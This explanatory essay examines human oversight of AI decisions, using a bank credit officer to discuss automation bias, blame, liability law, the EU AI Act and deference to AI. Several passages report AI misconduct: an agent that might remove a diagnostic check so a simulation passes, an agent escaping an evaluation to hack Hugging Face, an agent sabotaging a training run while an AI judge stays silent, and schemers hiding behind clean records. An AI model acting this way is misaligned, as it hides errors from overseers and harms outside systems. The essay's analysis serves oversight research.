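A reviewer's mistakes are visible only when the AI makes mistakes too. Suppose the credit officer handles 2,400 applications a month and the share of wrong recommendations she catches falls from 80% to 40%. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, she used to miss about five a month and now misses about 14, so her manager might notice. If the system improves until it makes only one mistake a month, the same decline takes her from missing about two a year to about seven. Her manager would need years of data to be sure anything had changed.

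She also gets less practice, because she sees only 12 wrong recommendations a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which people rarely need to correct, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". A company is least likely to pay for that training when everything is going well.

A good reputation can weaken checking even when it is undeserved. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated reviewers examined drafts for a client. When told that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true figure was 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true figure, they looked something up in every review. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the first group's briefs and in none of the second's. Reviewers who looked up a line exposing the error always corrected it, so those who missed it lacked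 effort rather than ability. Simulated reviewers may not behave like people, but the result fits Bainbridge's view that operators stop monitoring a machine properly after it has worked well for a long time.

Checking a good system less can be sensible. If it makes one mistake a month and each mistake costs little, the bank may not need the officer's review. In *Counting the Bandages*, checking less saved 21 minutes a draft, which would have been worthwhile if an error took less than about 95 minutes to fix. In the experiment, an error took 600 minutes. The bank can make the same calculation only if someone has counted the mistakes and knows what they cost.

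Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* how losing the ability to check AI could lead to further loss. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour such plans, and the next reviewer will find it even harder to stay alert. They present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has occurred. Each step is plausible, though, and a developer who looked only at approval rates would see what looked like steady improvement.

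### Taking decisions back

The loss of skill matters most if people ever want to do the work themselves again. After a large handoff like the one described earlier, the AIs might return decisions to humans, for example because they concluded that the handoff had been a mistake or that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy enough for the next stage. Keeping human institutions in place would make this return easier.

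One reader of this proposal replied that the institutions could formally survive while the people in them forgot how to govern. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work. If they only answer the AIs' questions and comment on the AIs' plans, they no longer practise coming up with options, choosing under pressure and seeing a decision through. They also tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that taught them to judge. Their comments might still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to write such plans.

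People don't have to have done a job to judge it, but they probably do need regular practice at making their own judgements and finding out whether they were right. Doing the work is one way to get that practice, and editors and auditors show that there are others. A good editor may never have written a novel, but reads hundreds of manuscripts, argues with authors about them and finds out how readers respond. An auditor doesn't keep the client's books, but has usually trained in accounting and can compare the books with bank statements that the client didn't write. Both learned to judge through practice, feedback and independent evidence, as one would expect from Bainbridge's view of knowledge, rather than by approving whatever arrived.

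The argument applies more strongly to taking decisions back than to reviewing them. An editor can tell that a novel's ending fails and still be unable to write a better one. If the bank's scoring system broke down, a credit officer who was excellent at spotting bad recommendations might still be slow and unsure when assessing a borrower without a recommendation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from organisations to society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions could drift away from human interests even while people keep their formal rights. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Changes in one area would also make changes in the others harder to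 resist, for example if companies that run on AI used their wealth to shape the law. Pensioners have a great deal of political power despite doing little paid work, but this doesn't show that people in general would keep their influence, because pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. The paper's case is theoretical, and it doesn't claim to have measured such a drift.

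### What keeps the ability to check up

Mitchell and colleagues collected more than 20 remedies for people who oversee AI agents. Some change the software. Before an important approval, it could ask reviewers what evidence would change their minds. It could also group related actions so that people can judge them together, or ask for permission only when a decision needs human judgement. Others change the job. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, choose reviewers who know the subject, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

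Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research but don't test the remedies themselves. They make a good case that software alone isn't enough, because better explanations won't help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject, and people may agree with an explanation that is wrong. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but the Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, at least for doctors who keep doing most of the work.

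If the credit officer records her own decision before she sees the recommendation, it can't sway that decision, and the bank gets a record of where the two disagree. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs that made people think for themselves, including one that asked for their answer first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked these designs less.

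The main drawback is time, because the officer has to do the whole assessment herself and then compare it with the system's. Bainbridge cited a study in which a control system performed worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his work. With four minutes for each file, the officer would soon be recording guesses. The bank could ask her to record her assessment before seeing the system's on a random tenth of her files, and give her enough time for those.

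**AI assistance for reviewers.** An assistant can make up for a shortage of time, but the 416-person study described earlier showed that it can also keep people from making corrections they would otherwise have made. It may work better when it points to a specific problem that the person can confirm, such as a step in a proof that doesn't follow. Two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, tried this in 2026 by offering authors feedback on their papers from a Google tool. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful and that 35.4% of authors of theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported and don't measure the errors the tool missed.

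The assistant also needs protection from misleading cues. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which misleading labels on code made AI reviewers worse at finding flaws. Warning the reviewers about the labels didn't restore their ability, but removing the labels did. A bank that used a second AI to check loans could likewise hide the first system's recommendation from the second.

**Practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted this training to teach general problem-solving rather than set responses to particular faults. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their usual task without AI.

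This is a sensible precaution, but the colonoscopy studies offer little direct support for it. After their centres introduced AI, the Polish doctors still did an average of about 34 colonoscopies each without it in three months. If AI did cause their decline, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. Feedback may matter more than the amount of practice, which is another reason for the officer to practise on old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

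**Limiting volume to what people can review** addresses the shortage of time most directly, but it reduces output. By April 2026, the software company had 1.5 times its original number of reviewers. At the old pace and standard, they could have reviewed about 1.5 times the original volume, which is half of what the company actually produced. Few companies would give up half their output when there was no sign that quality had fallen.

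He and colleagues recommend a less drastic version. They say companies should set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can go in without human review. Bainbridge had proposed something similar for control rooms. She wrote that if an operator had to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the operator could follow, even if that was less efficient. The case for such limits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

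The credit officer spends 24 minutes on each file, so she can review 20 applications a day, but the bank sends her 120. The bank could hire five more officers, turn applicants away, or have her review the 20 riskiest applications while it grants or declines the other 100 without a signature. The last option is the cheapest, and it would at least keep her name off loans that nobody had time to read.

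## Responsibility without the ability to check

If the bank takes the credit officer's signature off the 100 loans a day she has no time to read, nobody can accuse her of approving them carelessly. But some of those decisions will still be wrong, and an applicant or a regulator may ask who should be held responsible. If the bank leaves her signature on, it can easily name her, though that may be unfair.

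### Blame, liability and accountability

People use "responsible" to mean several things. Someone is *morally responsible* for a harm if she deserves blame for it. She is *legally liable* if the law can make her pay for it, stop causing it or accept a punishment. She is *accountable* within an organisation if she has to explain the harm to someone who can impose consequences, such as a manager who decides her bonus.

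These often fall on the same person, but not always. Suppose the bank's system confuses a loan applicant, Maria, with a bankrupt woman of the same name and recommends refusing the loan. The officer signs the refusal after four minutes.

| | What it depends on | Who might bear it here |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | What people knew and could have done | The managers who allowed four minutes a file |
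| Legal liability | What the law says, which may not require fault | The bank |
| Organisational accountability | The bank's rules about who explains what | The officer who signed |

A trust handoff in the checking sense requires only that people be answerable for the results, whether or not they deserve blame.

### The argument against blaming the reviewer

The argument that the officer doesn't deserve blame has four steps:

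1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that they might cause it, and had enough control to avoid it.
2. A reviewer who lacks the capacity to check cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, or cannot stop them in time.
3. She therefore lacks the knowledge or the control that blame requires.
4. So it is unfair to blame her for the errors she misses.

The idea that responsibility requires knowledge and control is at least as old as Aristotle. He excused people who acted under force or in ignorance, unless their ignorance was their own fault. He noted that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober.

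The officer can reject any recommendation, but this gives her little control over mistakes she can't identify. If 8% of recommendations are wrong, as in the careful month described earlier, about 10 of her 120 files each day contain a mistake. Without knowing which, she could be sure of stopping them only by rejecting all 120 recommendations, including about 110 that were right.

The argument doesn't excuse a reviewer who has the time and skill to check but doesn't bother. The officer might still deserve blame for giving a false assurance, even if she doesn't deserve it for missing the error. She may not know that the system has confused Maria with someone else, but she knows that she isn't reading the files properly. By signing, she tells the bank and its regulators that a person has assessed the application.

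How much blame she deserves depends on her alternatives. If she told her manager that four minutes wasn't enough and he told her to carry on or find another job, she deserves little. If she kept quiet because the bank paid her a bonus for volume, she helped create the problem.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from cars, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone the roles are reversed, and the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

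One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed. A presidential commission concluded that their actions had turned a minor failure into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

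*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin's commentary for a Harvard law and technology journal, applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received probation.

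This case is less clear than Three Mile Island. The driver chose to watch television, and someone watching the road might have braked in time. But the company had created the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and decades of research had shown that people do such jobs badly. The driver could deserve some of the blame without deserving nearly all of it.

Htin also describes a trap for social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. A social worker may reasonably decide that following the software is safer for her career, since she can at least say she did what it recommended.

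### The responsibility gap

Elish worried about the wrong person being blamed, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias had worried in 2004 that there might be nobody who deserved the blame. In *The responsibility gap*, he pointed out that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither may be able to predict or control it well enough to deserve blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for some of the harm they did.

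The two problems can occur together. If a bank investigates a bad decision and finds nobody clearly at fault, it may blame the person who approved it.

However, people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they couldn't have predicted the particular harm. A restaurant owner who leaves chicken out of the fridge doesn't know which customer will fall ill. Likewise, nobody at the bank could have predicted that the system would confuse Maria with her namesake, but the managers could have known that some of the system's recommendations would be wrong and that four minutes was too little time to catch them. This narrows Matthias's gap to failures that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed, and people already accept that some accidents have no culprit.

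### Tracing responsibility to earlier decisions

The restaurant example relies on what philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he deserves blame because he chose to drink and drive. In the same way, responsibility for Maria's refusal might trace back to whoever installed the system or set the officer's workload.

Tracing works well if one manager doubled the workload against the officer's advice, but it is harder if the workload grew gradually. At 10% a month, 20 applications a day becomes more than 120 in 19 months, and five different managers might each have approved a few of the increases. None of them made a choice as reckless as driving drunk. Each could say that the previous increase had caused no trouble, and might have believed it, because the system's errors are hard to notice.

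That excuse is weaker for the bank than for any one manager. The bank could have assigned someone to find out how many errors the officer still caught, and it could have limited her workload. If it did neither, it failed to look for a well-known problem, even though no individual manager intended to let her review become useless.

Responsibility can also lie outside the bank. If the supplier exaggerated the system's accuracy, managers who relied on the supplier's figures deserve less blame than managers who never asked for any. The officer may still share responsibility if she helped to hide the problem.

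### Liability without blame

A victim who needs compensation may not care who deserves blame. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI.

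Schneier's example is Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

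That case still turned on fault, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. Htin favours this approach, known as negligence, over making developers pay regardless of fault, which he thinks could discourage innovation and threaten open-source development. American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if

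B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

At the bank, reviewing an application carefully takes 20 minutes longer than signing it quickly, or about 67 extra hours for 200 applications. At $60 an hour, B, the cost of careful review, is about $4,000. Earlier, careful review stopped 10 wrong recommendations but introduced five new mistakes, so it prevented five on balance. If each mistake costs an applicant $2,000 on average, the expected loss from skipping the review is $10,000. Because that is more than B, the bank would be negligent to skip it, assuming it owes applicants a duty of care. The officer can't take the same precaution because she doesn't control how much time she has.

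The formula works badly when no amount of time would make checking possible. Htin imagines a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns that doctors cannot see. B is effectively infinite for a doctor asked to verify the result, so the doctor isn't negligent for failing to do it, and the patient may have nobody to sue. Htin proposes moving the duty to hospitals and other deployers, which would have to design oversight that people can actually perform. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard.

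This would put the burden on people who can do something about the problem. But a developer could follow a recognised process, document every step and still sell a system that nobody can check, so the standard would have to test whether reviewers catch errors, as well as whether the developer has the right paperwork.

Liability can therefore compensate Maria even though the officer didn't deserve blame. It does less to prevent the mistake, because prevention depends on what the bank changes to avoid having to pay.

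### Accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains why the threat of personal consequences doesn't work on AI in the same way as it does on people. An institution that delegates a task to a person relies partly on the fact that the person's own future depends on how the task goes. An AI system has no career, professional reputation or freedom to lose, and the consequences of its actions fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this *accountability asymmetry*.

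His main example is an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic check that had warned of a problem. Either change would complete the task but hide evidence that the science was wrong. A human scientist would know that colleagues might discover the shortcut and that this could end her career. The agent has no career to lose, though its training might lead it to avoid the shortcut, or a monitor might block it.

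Retraining or shutting down a model that misbehaves may resemble punishment, but DeBardeleben argues that the threat of punishment affects a person before she acts, whereas retraining changes the model afterwards. An AI's ability to predict consequences doesn't solve this problem either. An agent might correctly predict that a looser tolerance will conceal an error and choose it anyway, because its task was to make the simulation finish.

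Future AI systems might care about their own survival or reputation, in which case penalties could deter them. DeBardeleben thinks deliberately building such systems would be risky, since they might resist shutdown or hide their mistakes to keep their authority.

DeBardeleben applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue" because the phrase draws attention away from OpenAI's choices. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed.

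The paper offers an argument without measurements, and it doesn't establish how much of people's good conduct comes from fear of consequences. A conscientious scientist might keep the diagnostic check even if nobody would notice its removal. But the asymmetry is real, and it exposes a flaw in the common practice of adding a human signature to an AI's decision. The bank may rely on the officer's signature as the missing deterrent because she has a job to lose. Signing does give her a reason to avoid mistakes, but it doesn't help her find them in four minutes, and it has no effect on the system that made the recommendation.

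DeBardeleben agrees that companies should be liable for the AI they deploy, but wants that liability to take the form of controls before an action takes place. The component that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it, and the reviewer should have different information or a different task. A second AI isn't automatically independent. He cites an Anthropic simulation in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report it.

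### Who loses trust after a mistake

Customers may lose trust in the person they deal with even when an AI helps correct a mistake. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 157 people recruited online played students planning their courses with a human adviser. Participants could not check the advice themselves. Some had an adviser who worked alone, some had one who could ask an AI to verify the plan, and others had one whose conversations an AI monitored automatically.

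In half the versions, the adviser at first missed that the student had picked an invalid course. The adviser or the AI then caught the error, so every student ended up with a valid schedule. Students who saw the error still rated the adviser as less expert, less honest and less well-meaning, and were less willing to use the adviser again. The AI gained no significant trust from catching the error. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in automatically also made no significant difference.

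Kim and colleagues infer that people continued to hold the human adviser responsible, but they measured trust and didn't ask about responsibility. The adviser had made a mistake, so it was reasonable for students to think less of the adviser. The AI was always right when it stepped in, so the experiment didn't test the situation that worried Elish, in which a machine fails and a person takes the blame. With this sample, the study could also have missed small effects. The drop in trust was generally smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but this might be due to chance.

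The result still suggests that banks and hospitals may not protect their staff by adding an AI safety net. Customers may get better decisions but direct their disappointment at the employee in front of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest aim, since earlier research found that instructions and training don't reliably prevent the bias.

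For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as facial images, at least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control.

These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one standard.

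Htin criticises laws of this kind for requiring oversight without ensuring that people can provide it. He argues that if a regulator demands a task people can't reliably perform, companies will break the law just by operating the system, and the human overseer will take the blame.

The Act partly addresses his point. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The officer's bank could break this rule by assigning oversight to someone who knew nothing about lending or had no power to reject a recommendation.

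The Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. A regulator could reasonably decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. Until one does, a bank might believe it complies because its officer is well trained and has an override button, even though she never has time to use it properly.

### When a score becomes the decision

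European data protection law takes another approach, making people's rights depend on whether a human decided anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then people can usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

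In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's protection, because the agency could have said it didn't make the decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

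This resembles Kokotajlo's point that approving nearly everything an AI suggests still hands it the decisions. It also matters to Maria, because a token signature could otherwise take away her right to contest an automated refusal. The SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a bank runs its own system and an officer signs the result. But European data protection authorities have said that companies can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

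Courts still have to work out what counts as drawing strongly on a score. As with the earlier prediction test, a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show it. Better evidence would be how much time the officer had and whether she ever changed a wrong recommendation.

### The German ruling on AI summaries

A company that offers an AI system may argue that its users should have checked the output. Google made this argument in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), rejected it on 28 May.

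The claimants were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the publisher's shop name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary that followed described the business as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It had mixed the publisher up with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first source listed didn't mention the publisher.

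Google argued that users could follow the links to check the summary and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that people are normally still liable for a false statement even if others could disprove it with further research. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without turning to the article inside. The summary made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

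LG München I also considered who could check the claims. A search engine can't easily check whether other people's websites are accurate, which is one reason German courts have limited its liability for ordinary search results. But Google could compare its own summary with the pages it was based on, and it hadn't done so even after the publisher complained. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. The German law it applied didn't require it to find Google at fault.

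The ruling is only an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days later, a Berlin court sided with Google in a trademark case about AI summaries that recommended cheaper versions of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court didn't treat the summaries as Google's own commercial communication because they stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source.

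The Munich ruling also protects the publisher but not the people who believed the AI's summary. If the credit officer refused the publisher a loan because of the summary, she would still have to explain to her manager why she hadn't opened the links.

Google could not check every summary by hand. Schneier calculates that an error rate of 10% on more than 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would overwhelm any human staff. Google would have to rely on automated checks or show fewer summaries. Schneier thinks it would be good if the ruling forced Google to make serious errors very rare.

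### Contesting a decision from outside

Maria knows that she has never been bankrupt, but the officer doesn't. She could correct the system's mistake in a minute if someone told her about it. To contest a decision, people in her position need a reason they can dispute, a reviewer with the power to change the result, and a remedy that comes in time.

A letter telling a loan applicant that she "did not meet our lending criteria" gives her nothing to dispute. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who don't know why an algorithm refused them can't challenge an unfair or mistaken result. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions by certain high-risk systems that significantly affect people. AlgoSoc says people can ask the organisation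 that used the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The GDPR may entitle Maria to more detail. In a 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her credit profile, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the bank told Maria that it would have approved her loan without the bankruptcy, she would know what to dispute.

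Her complaint also has to reach someone who can see the original records, has time to compare them with Maria's evidence, and can overturn the refusal without the supplier's permission. A call-centre worker who sees only the same score can't help her, and neither can an appeals officer who has four minutes for each case and usually defers to the system.

Getting a correction can be slow even for a company with lawyers, as the Munich publisher found. It complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints at that email address and referred the publisher to an online form. The publisher filled in the form, but a similar summary appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The court granted the publisher's injunction 115 days after the first complaint. Google had changed the summary by then,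 but anyone who had searched for the publisher in the meantime might have taken their business elsewhere.

Maria may have even less time. If the seller of the house she wants will wait only two weeks and her appeal takes six, she loses the house even if she wins the appeal. The bank could deal with urgent appeals first, or give her a provisional offer while it checks whether the bankruptcy is hers.

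Appeals give the bank information it doesn't have, but they can't replace its own checks. Suppose 12 of the system's 16 wrong recommendations in a month are approvals and four are refusals. People who receive loans they can't afford are unlikely to complain until they struggle to repay them. If two of the four wrongly refused applicants appeal and both succeed, the bank corrects those two mistakes but still has to find the other 14 itself.

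## When trust without checking is justified

Finding mistakes costs money, and in some work nobody can find them. If the bank's system seems to recognise good biotechnology loans and none of the bank's officers can, the bank has to lend on the system's recommendation or not make those loans. An AI company faces a similar choice, with far more at stake, when its models do research that its staff can't follow.

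People who oppose relying on AI in this position can argue from three premises:

1. Without checking, safety depends on the AI's competence and aims.
2. A track record supports trust only in cases like those already seen, and it is weak evidence about an AI that behaves well for strategic reasons.
3. The stakes grow with reliance.

If all three are true, then as people rely more on an unchecked AI, they risk more, and the evidence behind their trust covers less of what could go wrong.

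### What a good record can support

The first premise leaves out limits on what the AI can do. The earlier cap on small loans, for example, limited the bank's loss to $240,000 before the evening audit, whatever the system's competence or aims. An AI may also be too weak to do serious harm, or something else may check its work, as the Lean program does for a proof no mathematician has read. So the premise applies only when an AI could do serious damage and nothing else would stop it.

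The part of the second premise about new cases is simple statistics. Suppose the system has granted 3,000 small loans and the bank's audits found no serious mistakes in any of them. By a standard rule of thumb, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below 3 in 3,000, or one in 1,000. But this holds only if the next loans resemble the last ones. If the bank starts lending to biotechnology companies, the audits of small loans are almost no evidence of how well the system will do.

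The claim about strategy concerns *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding agent is scheming. A perfect schemer would do nothing wrong until it could get away with it. Its record would look exactly like an honest agent's, so the company should still put the chance at 10% after 3,000 clean tasks.

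A clumsier schemer might give itself away once in 1,000 tasks. It would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a slip, so a clean record should lower the company's estimate from 10% to about 0.5%. If the company would notice only half of the slips, a clean record should lower its estimate only to about 2.4%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how well the AI can hide and how reliably people notice its slips.

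A company can miss serious incidents even when it searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search makes the record more convincing, although it relied on Claude to review other Claude models' behaviour.

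Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are designed to reveal bad aims, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Good behaviour by today's models also doesn't establish how later ones will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), thought that most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. He wrote the original version for colleagues at Anthropic, who had as much experience with its models as anyone.

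The third premise is true but incomplete, because the benefits of relying on AI grow too. If the bank puts ten times as many similar loans through its system, its expected profits and losses both rise about tenfold, and the trade-off is as good as before. The trade-off gets worse if the extra reliance makes ruin possible. A bank can absorb many small losses, but it can't use later profits to make up for a loss that closes it.

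Refusing to rely on AI can also be dangerous. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo imagines an arms race towards superintelligence that is about to turn into a world war. Leaders might then do best to put AIs in charge of research, diplomacy and military strategy, and hope that the AIs manage better than they would. He also suggests that the United States and China might use AIs to enforce an agreement, because neither could trust the other's leaders to keep their word. In both cases, either the AIs or the people could do terrible harm.

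With these amendments, the argument allows unchecked trust in some ordinary cases. If the bank can afford the worst result, it can let its system grant small loans without checking them. It can also do this if the record covers loans of the same kind and nothing suggests the system would behave differently on the next ones. The argument still counts against trusting a capable AI with new and dangerous work, unless the alternatives are worse.

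### Deferring to a more accurate system

People who favour deference point out that checking can make decisions worse. Suppose a loan officer would be right about 80% of applicants, the system is right about 92%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 248 of every 1,000 applicants, and the system will be right about 184 of those. If the officer overrules the system every time they disagree, the bank's accuracy falls from 92% to 80%. If she tosses a coin over each disagreement, it falls to 86%. She would do best to follow the system every time, which keeps accuracy at 92%.

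Philosophers call this the track-record argument, and they first applied it to human experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies it to "artificial epistemic authorities", AI systems that are reliably better placed than their users to know about some subject. Under what Lange calls *AI preemptionism*, a user should let such a system's verdict replace her own reasons instead of weighing the two together. This view is most appealing when she knows little about the subject or her own evidence conflicts. Software also doesn't get tired, and Lange notes that it may have fewer conflicts of interest than a human expert.

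Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism. No authority knows everything, and a user who has seen an AI succeed many times may wrongly assume that it has already considered what she knows. She may also find it hard to discover that she has trusted the wrong authority, because an AI may show none of the hesitation or self-contradiction that a human expert might, and may also select the information she would use to judge it. If the AI gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who adopts it in place of her own reasoning depends on something she doesn't understand.

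That last objection applies more to a system that labels an X-ray than to a chatbot, which will give long explanations. But a fluent explanation could lead a doctor to replace good reasons with bad ones, as Lumbroso's worry about invented reasons suggests.

In place of preemptionism, Lange proposes a *total evidence* view, in which the AI's verdict is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He says the user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

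- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human expert or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, she should defer.

The arithmetic above assumes that the officer can't tell which disagreements she is right about, but in the fourth situation she sometimes can. In the careful month described earlier, she rejected 15 recommendations and was right about ten, so the bank gained from her judgement even though the system was very accurate. Likewise, if Maria phones to say that she has never been bankrupt, the officer has evidence that the system probably lacks, and she should look into it however good the system's record is.

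In practice, Lange's view is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests, because a user defers whenever none of the four situations applies. It still requires some checking, but the user doesn't always have to do it herself. The bank can find out once, for all its officers, which kinds of loan the system handles well and whether it is biased. The officer then has to notice disagreement and new evidence. This is less work than reassessing each applicant, but it may still be too much to do in four minutes.

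Lange also argues that his view would slow the loss of expertise by keeping people engaged. He offers no measurements, and an officer who follows a rule to defer in most cases may not get much practice. That is another reason to have her assess some files before she sees the recommendation.

### Delegating every decision or only some

A system can know more than its user and still have different goals. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) study a person deciding whether to let an AI choose for her. She has to consider how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it will encounter.

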